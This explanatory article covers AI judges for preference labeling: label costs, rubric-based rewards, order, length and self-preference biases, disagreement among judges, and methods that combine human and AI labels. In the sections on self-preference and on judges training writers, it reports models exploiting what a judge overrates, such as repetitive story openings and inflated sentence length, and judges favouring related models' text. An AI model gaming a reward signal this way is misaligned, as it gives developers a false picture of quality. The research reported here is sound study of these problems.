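cost per label = number of verdicts × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)

Lee and colleagues calculated that labeling a pair of summaries took two verdicts from the AI judge, each using 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, the label cost about 6 cents. They estimated that a human label cost 67 cents, based on Google Cloud's annotation prices.

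Prices have since fallen. At an illustrative $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the same label costs about half a cent. That is consistent with Lambert's 2026 estimate of less than 1 cent, which uses GPT-4o as its example.

A typical chatbot comparison is only slightly longer. In UltraFeedback, the average prompt has 185 tokens and the average answer 305, so a prompt, two answers and a short set of instructions come to roughly 1,000 tokens. At the same illustrative prices, the cost depends mainly on how much the judge writes:

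| Procedure | Verdicts | Tokens written per verdict | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, one order | 1 | 1 | 0.25 cents |
| Verdict only, both orders | 2 | 1 | 0.5 cents |
| Short explanation, both orders | 2 | 100 | 0.7 cents |
| Long reasoning, both orders | 2 | 2,000 | 4.5 cents |
| Long reasoning, both orders, five times each | 10 | 2,000 | 22.5 cents |

Lambert's figure therefore holds for quick verdicts but not for long reasoning. Even the most expensive procedure in the table costs less than 4% of the $6 for a 12-minute human judgement. An AI judge that writes short explanations would cost $70 for 10,000 pairs, compared with $180,000 for three people to judge each pair. Judging stories costs more because they are longer. A typical English pair from WritingPreferenceBench has about 2,300 tokens, so a verdict in both orders would cost a little over 1 cent.

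Scoring during training can become expensive because the judge has to evaluate every new answer. In the Norwegian study, it scored 1,024 answers per step. If the judge read about 700 tokens per answer, that would cost $1.80 per step, or $1,800 for 1,000 steps. If it also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the total would rise to about $22,000. A developer can avoid these charges by running an open model, as the Norwegian team did, but still has to pay for the computing.

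Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) give a similar estimate for larger batches in *Codifying the Judge*. 20,000 labels from GPT-4 would cost $364 for one dataset and $296 for another, or 1.8 and 1.5 cents per label. They also tested a cheaper method, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 small programs that score answers, for example by checking whether an answer stays on topic. The programs cost about $7 per dataset to write and can then label any number of pairs at no further charge.

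Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's labels. But all the reward models scored between 52% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%, so this is weak evidence that the programs' labels are good. The programs also measure only what code can detect, so they are probably unsuited to judging prose.

### Rubrics as rewards

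An AI judge can also score answers against a rubric. The model being trained writes several answers, the judge scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert dates the rise of this approach to late 2024 and 2025.

A simple way to calculate the score is to add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, subtract a penalty for any listed mistakes, and divide by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, and the model gives these two answers:

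- **Answer 1:** "It is worth noting that air molecules scatter blue light more than red, which is, in essence, truly fascinating."
- **Answer 2:** "The sky is blue because air molecules scatter sunlight."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names scattering by air molecules | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Is a single sentence | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that blue light scatters more than red | 3 | Yes | No |
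| Has no unnecessary words | 1 | No | Yes |
| Claims that the sky reflects the sea | −2 | No | No |

The positive weights add up to 13. Answer 1 scores (5 + 4 + 3) / 13 = 0.92, and answer 2 scores (5 + 4 + 1) / 13 = 0.77. Training would therefore favour the wordy answer. Answer 2 would score higher only if the weight for economy were above 3. The developer can see and change this trade-off, whereas in a conventional reward model it would be hidden among the parameters.

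Developers need a rubric for every prompt, so they usually have a language model write the rubrics from a template. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that specifies 7 to 20 criteria. It classes critical facts as "Essential", and conciseness and "nice-to-have style or extra depth" as "Optional". Another template calls for criteria that are as objective as possible, so that graders can apply them consistently. "Includes exactly five artifacts" fits that requirement much better than "has a distinctive voice". The templates thus put accuracy and completeness ahead of style.

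People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they do so before the judge sees any answers. Anthropic used 16 principles to produce 182,831 labels, or about 11,400 per principle. For rubrics, human experts may write the criteria, at several hundred dollars for a difficult task, or supply only the template and some model answers. Mistakes at this stage affect many more labels than those of a careless annotator, who spoils only the pairs they label. For example, a template that makes style optional affects every rubric written from it.

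## Where AI judges depart from human judgement

An AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, while different people mostly make different ones. Lambert's rule of thumb for this difference is that human labels have more noise and AI labels have more bias.

### Noise and bias

Suppose one answer in every pair is better and each annotator picks it 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if at least two of them are:

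0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78

By the same reasoning, a majority of five annotators is right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. An AI judge that picked the better answer in 80% of pairs, and always gave the same verdict on the same pair, would be more accurate than a single annotator or a majority of three. It would be less accurate than a majority of five, because asking it repeatedly would not raise its accuracy above 80%.

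The calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently and that all pairs are equally hard. Both assumptions fail when people share a bias, such as overlooking errors in confident answers. Suppose that, because of such a bias, only 20% of annotators choose correctly on one pair in ten, and that they do well enough on the other pairs to average 70% overall. A majority vote of five annotators is then right 82% of the time, and even a vote of a thousand would reach only 90%, because most annotators get the same pairs wrong. More human labels don't correct a strong shared bias, just as more verdicts from one AI judge don't correct that judge's bias.

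Bias also harms training more than random noise does. If 70% of the labels on a certain kind of pair favour the better answer and the errors are random, a reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula will score that answer about 0.85 points higher. The gap is smaller than it should be, but the better answer still scores higher. If an AI judge consistently prefers padded answers to concise ones, the reward model learns to give padding higher scores, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model pad its answers more.

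### How often judges and people agree

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared the choices of 50 judges with existing labels on eight benchmarks. All the judges were models that anyone can download, with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. The table shows their average agreement with the labels, both from a single reading of each pair and after averaging over both orders of the answers.

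| Benchmark | What it contains | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, easy pairs | Good answers against clearly flawed ones | 69.0% | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended chat questions | 62.6% | 69.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | Harder pairs on several skills | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| Arena | Votes by visitors to the website | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 55.1% | 58.2% |
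| JudgeBench | Difficult questions with a correct answer | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | Pairs in which the worse answer looks better | 48.3% | 45.6% |

The averages include some very small models, so a developer who picks a strong judge can expect better results. The order of the tasks is more informative than the averages, because it shows that judges do well when one answer is obviously flawed and poorly when the flaw is hard to find or the choice depends on the voter's taste.

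On MT-Bench, the average AI judge matched human labels 69.7% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. If people's errors are independent, 64.6% agreement means that each person picks the better answer 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then match one person's labels 77% of the time, which is more often than these judges did. A judge can also agree with people more often by sharing their biases, without being any more accurate.

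### Answer order

A judge reads both answers as one continuous text, so it processes an answer differently depending on whether it comes first or second. If the answers seem about equally good, a slight preference for one position can decide the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the internal activity of 41 judges and found specific pathways that carried this preference, which they could switch off.

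Most developers use the simpler remedy of showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Across the eight benchmarks, this raised average agreement with the labels from 57.7% to 62.5%.

The exception is LLMBar, where averaging lowered agreement. On pairs in which the worse answer looks better, a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, which is more often than a judge that goes by appearance. Averaging removed the effect of order, so the judges' preference for longer or more polished answers had more influence on the result.

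Training can make an AI judge more sensitive to the order in which it sees the options. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked each version of OLMo-2 which of two stories was more creative. Swapping the order of the stories changed the untrained model's probabilities by 15 percentage points on average and the fully trained model's by 37.

### Length

Length is easy to detect, and in much preference data the longer answer is more complete, so a judge can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer would match the labels 79.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the average judge.

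The judges' internal activity contained more information about the human label than their verdicts did. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier to predict the label from that activity, and it was right 84.6% of the time. It did so partly by learning that shorter answers win on this benchmark. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, it still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a classifier trained on shuffled labels. Most customers of commercial models can't use this method because it requires access to the judge's internal activity.

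Whether AI judges favour longer answers more than people do depends on which people they are compared with. In their study of citations, Hou and colleagues compared people with four AI judges on two sets of answers to scientific questions. In the larger set, SciArena, length had no reliable effect on researchers' choices, but the judges Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. In the other, ResearchQA, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win with human annotators. The three general-purpose judges also favoured longer answers there, but only by 5.9 to 11.2 points. ResearchQA has only 169 usable comparisons, and all are between the same two models, so the apparent preference for length may partly be a preference for one model's answers.

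Telling a judge to ignore length seems to do little. When Hou's team added that instruction, all four judges kept at least 97% of their verdicts. Controlling the length of the answers is more reliable. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that models asked to write a section of a research paper sometimes wrote two or three times as much as the human author, which tended to raise their scores. They therefore gave each model the original section's word count as a target. A program gave full credit for 88–115% of the target and reduced the score to zero over a further 20%.

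### Text by the judge or its relatives

Several studies have found that AI judges favour their own writing. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini's review of this work, Wataoka and colleagues attributed this in 2024 to a preference for predictable text. Judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges could easily predict, whoever had written it. A model can easily predict its own text, so this preference looks like favouritism.

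The same effect can occur indirectly. If a developer trains model Y on example answers written by model X, Y picks up some of X's habits. X may then favour Y's answers over a competitor's, even though it is not judging its own text. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025) and showed that judges favour models related to them through training data or a common ancestor. This matters for RLAIF because developers often use one strong model to write the examples, label the pairs and test the result. Each step then favours that model's style, and the final test may show an improvement that people would not notice.

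The size of the effect is hard to separate from other differences between judges. In one of Li, Jin and colleagues' experiments, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote sections of research papers. Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 then scored those sections and the human originals from 0 to 10 against three sets of rubrics. The table shows how much higher each judge scored the human text.

| Judge used to develop the rubrics | Lead according to GPT-5.6 | Lead according to Muse Spark 1.1 |
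|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (first set) | 1.65 | 2.76 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (second set) | 0.52 | 0.81 |

In all three rows, the judge used to develop the rubrics gave the human text a larger lead than the other judge did. Muse Spark rated its own text more favourably than GPT-5.6 did in the first row, which suggests mild self-preference, but the other two rows show the reverse. Muse Spark may still have some preference for its own writing, but this experiment can't isolate it.

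The usual remedy is a judge from an unrelated family of models, but this helps only with habits specific to one family. When Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how familiar each story was to the trained versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, the two models' results largely agreed, with correlations of 0.68 on OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's. Much of what makes a model's prose familiar to related models is therefore a general chatbot style, which an unrelated judge may favour just as much.

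### How judges differ from one another

Switching to another judge can also introduce a new bias. In SciArena, all four AI judges favoured varied sources more strongly than people did, but they differed in how they treated the number of citations.

| Effect on the chance of winning (percentage points) | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
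| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | not significant | not significant | −12.8 |

Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, penalised additional citations nearly four times as heavily as people did. It had almost no preference for length, so a developer who chose it to avoid length bias would get a strong bias against citations instead.

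Annotators in the ResearchQA study also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. None of the AI judges showed a comparable penalty. The annotators could open the cited sources, while the judges were given only the text of the answers. The judges did respond when Hou's team tampered with the reference lists, but wrong, plausible publication years reduced an answer's chance of winning more than obviously impossible years in the future.

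Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, studied why AI judges disagree. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality (leaving out two judges with severe order bias). For example, the 19 remaining judges split 8 to 11 on which of two home-workout plans was better, though all 19 rated plan B more specific and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated plan A more insightful.

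Judges thus often agree on an answer's qualities but weight them differently. Gemma 4 31B, for example, weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness. But judges also disagree about some of the most important qualities. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful.

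A developer might hope to cancel these differences by taking a majority vote of several judges. The same study suggests a limit. On average, a judge matched the reference labels 66.5% of the time. If the judges made independent errors, two of them would agree on about 55% of pairs:

0.665² + 0.335² = 0.55

They actually agreed on 74.0%. Some pairs are easier than others, which raises agreement, and some of the labels came from AI models or were wrong. Even so, the gap suggests that different judges share many of their errors, so five judges provide much less evidence than five independent opinions would.

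### Expert writing against model writing

Language models wrote every text in WritingPreferenceBench, where general-purpose judges did little better than chance. Li, Jin and colleagues instead tested whether judges would recognise expert human writing placed next to a model's. Each of their 52 examples was one of 13 computer science papers with its abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion removed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote replacements of about the same length and also served as the judges.

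The judges saw the rest of the paper and both versions of the missing section, in both orders, and reasoned step by step before choosing. They preferred the model's version in 33 to 44 of the 52 examples (63.5% to 84.6%), depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges graded the sections against rubrics that GPT-5.6 designed, the model's version scored higher every time.

The rubrics partly explain this result. They listed the claims, methods and findings that a good section of that paper should convey. Models tend to fit all of these into any section they write, producing what the team calls a "mini-paper". A human author leaves most of them out because they appear elsewhere in the paper, and loses points for each omission.

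The team then searched for better instructions for writing rubrics. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the competing sections, generated the rubrics and scored the results. After each round, a different model, Kimi K2.6, received the human and model versions' scores on 32 training examples and rewrote the instructions to raise the human version's score relative to the model's. On 20 examples from five other papers, the human version started 4.2 points behind on the 10-point scale and was 2.76 points ahead after five rounds. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's text. New rubrics of this kind also scored the human versions above those by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6.

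The reversal shows that a judge's verdict on writing depends heavily on the criteria it receives. It is weaker evidence that the tuned rubrics measure good writing:

- **The choice of experts.** An AI model chose the "expert" papers. Muse Spark rated 400 papers for writing quality and the team kept the top 13. No human reader confirmed that the original sections were better than the replacements, so the first judges may sometimes have been right.
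- **The goal of the search.** Kimi knew which version was human and had to make it win. The resulting instructions describe typical habits of language models and tell the judge to punish them, so the rubrics may partly detect AI text.
- **The criteria.** The heaviest one, with 35–40% of the weight, is whether a section avoids material that belongs elsewhere. Conciseness gets 15–20%, while rhythm and word choice don't appear.

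Under the tuned rubrics, human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the human paper was well written, but by only 0.37 points when it was poorly written. This supports the team's interpretation, because rubrics that only detected AI text should not produce that difference. However, an AI model again rated the papers.

The fiction experiment used better human writing, taken from novels by winners of the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes. Models had to continue the story for about 300 words. Under the original rubrics, the human passages scored 0.16 points higher than Muse Spark's, and tuning raised the lead to 2.77. The strong preference for model text therefore doesn't extend to every kind of writing.

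Li's team then used the tuned rubrics to train a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in 16 of 18 sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 story continuations. These margins are large, but the researchers did the judging themselves and compared the trained model with the original, not with a human expert.

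Training also made the model's sentences too long, and the judge did not penalise this. The average sentence in the model's stories grew from 13.4 to 27.1 words, compared with 17.1 in the human originals, while its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human text scores 10. The team corrected this with a program that measures twelve features, such as sentence length and punctuation, and rewards the model for staying close to the human author. The average sentence shrank to 19.7 words, a difference a reader might well notice, but the rubric score was still 8.2.

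### Whether training gives judges a taste for model prose

Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training changed models' stories far more than their taste as judges. This is evidence against one possible explanation for these verdicts, that the training that makes a model write like a chatbot also teaches it to prefer such writing. In 200 comparisons per judge, the preference for the more predictable story never grew by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten story prompts, so the estimate is rough, but growth of more than about five points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most.

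The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested models with 7 billion parameters on stories that other models had written, so their judges never had to choose between an expert and a machine. Their untrained OLMo-2 model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so some of the preference could come from pretraining. Li's judges may have rewarded thorough coverage rather than predictable wording.

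An AI judge's preference for predictable text may also be reasonable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but failed. When they made Zephyr's word choices more random, some stories contradicted themselves. In one, a river that had not existed for centuries was later "erased" from a map. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them.

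### When a more accurate judge trains a worse writer

Agreement with labels may be a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this in creative writing, using models from the Qwen3 family throughout:

1. They trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with upvotes deciding the winner. It matched the votes on 79% of new pairs.
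2. They trained smaller judges to predict the reference judge's choices. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first.
3. They used each small judge to train a writer. The writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and direct preference optimization made the writer more likely to produce stories like it.
4. The reference judge compared the writers' stories.

At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict predicted the reference judge's choices more accurately. But judges that gave only a verdict trained the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Within a single judge's training run, a version that was 79.2% accurate also trained a better writer than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

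A model being trained to write stories soon produces stories unlike the ones on which the researchers tested the judge. It also learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. A judge with fewer errors overall can do more harm if its errors are easier to exploit. Raychev and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, but they did not measure it.

"Better" in this experiment means better according to the reference judge, which also gave verdicts without reasoning and belonged to the same model family. Its agreement with the verdict-only judges could be a form of the bias towards models of the same family described above. When another Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of writer, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. No people read the stories, so the study shows a clear gap between two AI measures but gives little evidence of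 which writer people would prefer.

In one setting, 94% of the stories by the verdict-only judge's writer began with the same line at the point in training when the reference judge rated that writer highest, which suggests that readers would have had complaints. Neither an AI judge nor a human annotator can tell from a single pair that hundreds of other stories open the same way, but someone who read many stories in a row would soon notice.

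Li's team reports that strong judges were necessary. Of the four judges tested with the tuned rubrics, only Qwen3.5-27B still ranked Muse Spark's stories above the novelists' passages. This fits Raychev and colleagues' finding that training with larger judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. Together, the studies suggest that a more capable judge helps, but that a few extra points of accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may not.

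### Which people count as the standard

How closely AI judges match human judgement also depends on how researchers measure it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (*Too Good to Be Real?*, 2026) used votes on 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. For each question, they sorted the answers into four levels by number of votes and asked AI judges to rank one answer from each level. A correlation of 1 between a judge's ranking and the votes would mean that they always matched, and 0 that they were unrelated.

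| Judge | Average correlation with votes | Picked the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.18 | 16.4% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14.1% |
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14.0% |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 25.0% |

The last column probably makes the judges look worse than they were. The published median correlations are possible only if the judges often gave several answers the same rank, and a tie for first place may have counted as a miss. The correlations are still very low. A simple predictor based on scores for logic, emotion and expression reached 0.36, so the answers contained clues to their popularity.

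Zhang and colleagues also asked models to write answers for each level of popularity. For the higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among the real answers, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes, while emotional appeal and memorable expression were associated with more.

Then 100 people compared AI answers with real ones, and the result seems to contradict the votes. Annotators preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs, although in 93.3% they thought the real answer was more likely to have been written by a person. After the researchers removed some excess explanation from the AI answers, the figure was 67.4%.

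Votes and direct comparisons measure different things. Votes depend on when an answer appeared, how many people saw it and whether it amused them, while someone comparing two answers reads both in full and may value a thorough explanation more. The real answers also came from all four levels of popularity, so the AI's answers were often compared with ones that few users had liked.

Setting these results beside Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study of literary imitations shows how much the standard matters.

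| Who chose | What they compared | Share preferring the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 | Sections of well-rated research papers | 63.5–84.6% |
| 100 annotators | Answers from question-and-answer sites | 60.4% |
| Lay readers | Imitations of well-known authors | 56.0% |
| Writers with creative-writing training | Imitations of well-known authors | 17.3% |

The texts differ too much for a precise comparison, and the models in the last two rows are older. But in these studies, AI judges that prefer model text to human text agree with ordinary readers and disagree with trained writers. A developer who tests a judge against lay annotators could therefore find good agreement without learning that experts would reject its choices.

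## Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

For the price of having three people judge one pair, a developer can buy thousands of quick AI verdicts. Those verdicts have systematic biases, so a developer with a small budget for human labels wants to use it where those labels would change the result. One option is to give people only the pairs that are hard for an AI judge. Developers can also use human labels as examples for the judge or to measure the error in its average verdict. Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number of labels needed.

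### Sending the hard pairs to people

A human label adds nothing to a pair that the AI judge has already labelled correctly. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts which pairs would gain from a human label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the judge's probable mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task, some principles and a few examples.
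2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and calculates how far the labelled winner outscores the loser in each pair.
3. A large gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right. A small or negative gap makes the label doubtful, and people label some of these pairs. Where the gap is most negative, the method simply reverses the label.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels with large gaps. Steps 2 to 4 then start again.

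Xu's team at Microsoft tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and on Reddit summaries, using the datasets' existing labels as the human labels. They worked on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. The method needed human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7% of the summaries.

The next table shows how language models trained on the resulting labels performed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the starting model.

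| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The mixed labels did better than human labels alone, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving out noisy pairs. But the final judge was also an AI model, and it may have favoured answers shaped by another model's labels.

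If 6% were enough for a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the human labels would cost about $11,000 instead of $180,000. This estimate may be optimistic. The final reward models matched the human labels on 91.8% of new HH-RLHF pairs and 89.6% of new summary pairs. In Anthropic's original work, crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, so nobody should be able to predict the crowdworkers' choices that well. The test pairs were probably easier than the originals or had cleaner labels. Hard pairs may also take people longer than average to judge.

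Adding the human labels isn't enough by itself, because the AI labels outnumber them. In one experiment on HH-RLHF, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. The same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8% when they weren't repeated and the AI labels weren't filtered.

Routing also depends on the judge being right about the easy pairs. Xu and colleagues checked this by showing people a sample of high-gap pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, and found no serious problems. But the method could miss a consistent bias, because it is good at finding labels that break a pattern. If a judge consistently prefers padded prose, for example, the reward model learns that preference and gives padded answers much higher scores, so the method treats those labels as safe. If the judge occasionally picks the concise answer, that label looks like the mistake.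 A larger random sample of human labels would be a better check.

According to Lambert's textbook, research on routing favours human labels for a set of difficult pairs and AI labels for most of the rest, but no study has worked out the right balance across a broad range of tasks. Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human labels as the operation grows.

### Human labels as examples for the judge

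A human label can influence the labels of other pairs if the AI judge is given it as an example. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to clean up 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, keeping 26 million.

The first stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. For each pair, a language model described the task, including how objective and controversial it was, and wrote a guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators checked some of the pairs. They had to verify facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.

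In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. It then searched the remaining public pairs, whose existing labels it had not yet checked, for ones similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about:

number of similar pairs = 8 if the reward model was wrong, otherwise 8 × (1 − its confidence), rounded up

The team therefore selected eight similar pairs for each wrong answer, three for a correct answer with 70% confidence, and one for a correct answer with 90% confidence. Several language models then relabelled these pairs, using prompts that included similar pairs already labelled by people. The team combined the models' labels by voting.

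The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept a pair if the best reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise had the language models judge it again, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. As a further filter, the team trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs. About 5 million pairs passed because their original label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model.

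The team trained eight reward models on the resulting data. The best, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the strongest earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Attractive formatting was also much less likely to mislead the new model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive formatting, it scored 86.5%, compared with 54.0% for the earlier model. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which means that many of the original labels were probably wrong.

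With an earlier version of the dataset, training on another 12 million uncleaned pairs did not produce a better reward model than the first.

Liu and colleagues also tried to isolate the human contribution, using only the first round because repeating all eight would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human annotators. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs gave 0.9 points more than leaving the examples out.

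A separate experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written description and guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each row used a different set of pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels could therefore be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from people who had time, instructions and tools, including AI tools. Replacing AI labels with quick human ones might achieve very little.

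Examples also have to resemble the new pair in ways that matter to the annotator's preference. The search matched pairs by the conversation and the AI-written description, so a story about a dragon might bring up another dragon story. The judge could still miss an annotator's reason for preferring the plainer story.

### Correcting a measurement

Developers also use human labels to measure models. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to an old model's. An AI judge compares the two on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new model 60% of the time. Both the judge and human annotators then label another 500 prompts chosen at random. On these, the judge prefers the new model 61% of the time and people prefer it 54% of the time. The judge seems to overrate the new model by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 53%:

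corrected estimate = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's label) on the human-labelled sample

Statisticians call this combination of human and AI labels prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is right on average however biased the AI judge is, because the human labels provide a direct measure of its bias.

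A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than the human labels would be on their own. The tuned version avoids this by mixing the two:

tuned estimate = λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × human average

The weight λ depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with the human labels. If the two are uncorrelated, λ is 0 and the developer uses only the human average. In the example, if the judge and the humans agree on 80% of prompts, λ is about 0.6 and the tuned estimate is 53.4%.

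When AI labels are plentiful, the tuned version reduces the variance, a measure of how much the estimate would change from one sample to another:

variance with the judge = (1 − r²) × variance with human labels alone

Here r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, n human labels combined with many AI labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − r²) human labels alone. If the two models win about equally often and the judge errs equally in both directions, r is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 80% agreement gives r = 0.6.

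| Agreement with human labels | r | 500 human labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 68.3% | 0.37 | about 580 |
| 80% | 0.60 | about 780 |
| 90% | 0.80 | about 1,390 |

The first row is a real case from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes from Arena 68.34% of the time. To make the judge's labels more useful, the study trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and relies on the judge mainly in those cases.

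If AI and human labels agree 80% of the time, adding many AI labels to 500 human labels reduces the usual margin of error from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This is useful, but the developer still needs hundreds of human labels.

The human sample normally has to be random. If people label only the pairs that are hard for the judge, the judge will look worse than it is and the correction will be too large. So a developer who uses routing to build a training set can't use those labels directly in this formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to rank models when earlier results determine which models people compare next, and notes that most previous work assumed a fixed sampling scheme.

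The human labels also have to come from people. If annotators copy 30% of their labels from the AI judge, the sample will show only 70% of the judge's bias.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) suggests starting with a simpler approach, using the automatic scores to organise the human sample. It advises adding a statistical correction only if the gain in precision justifies the full cost.

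### Why a judge rarely halves the human labels needed

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how using even a highly accurate judge without a correction can go wrong when the models being tested are better than the judge.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, each model loses a point for every question it got right and the judge got wrong. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, even though model B answered more questions correctly.

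A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can overrate or underrate a model by as much as 20 percentage points. The errors for two models could go in opposite directions, so without further information a developer can be sure which should rank higher only if their scores differ by more than 40 points, and leading models usually differ by only a few.

Correcting the bias solves this problem, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels it can save. The proof applies when the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% and no higher than the score of the model being evaluated. In that case r² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

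Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. A judge with 90% agreement makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, it finds all 100 bad answers and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, r² is 0.44, and 500 human labels give the same precision as 900 would without the judge. In the worst case, the judge reaches 90% agreement by accepting everything, so its labels don't help identify the bad answers and save no human labels. If bad answers become rarer and the judge's error rate falls to match, the best possible r² approaches 0.5 without reaching it.

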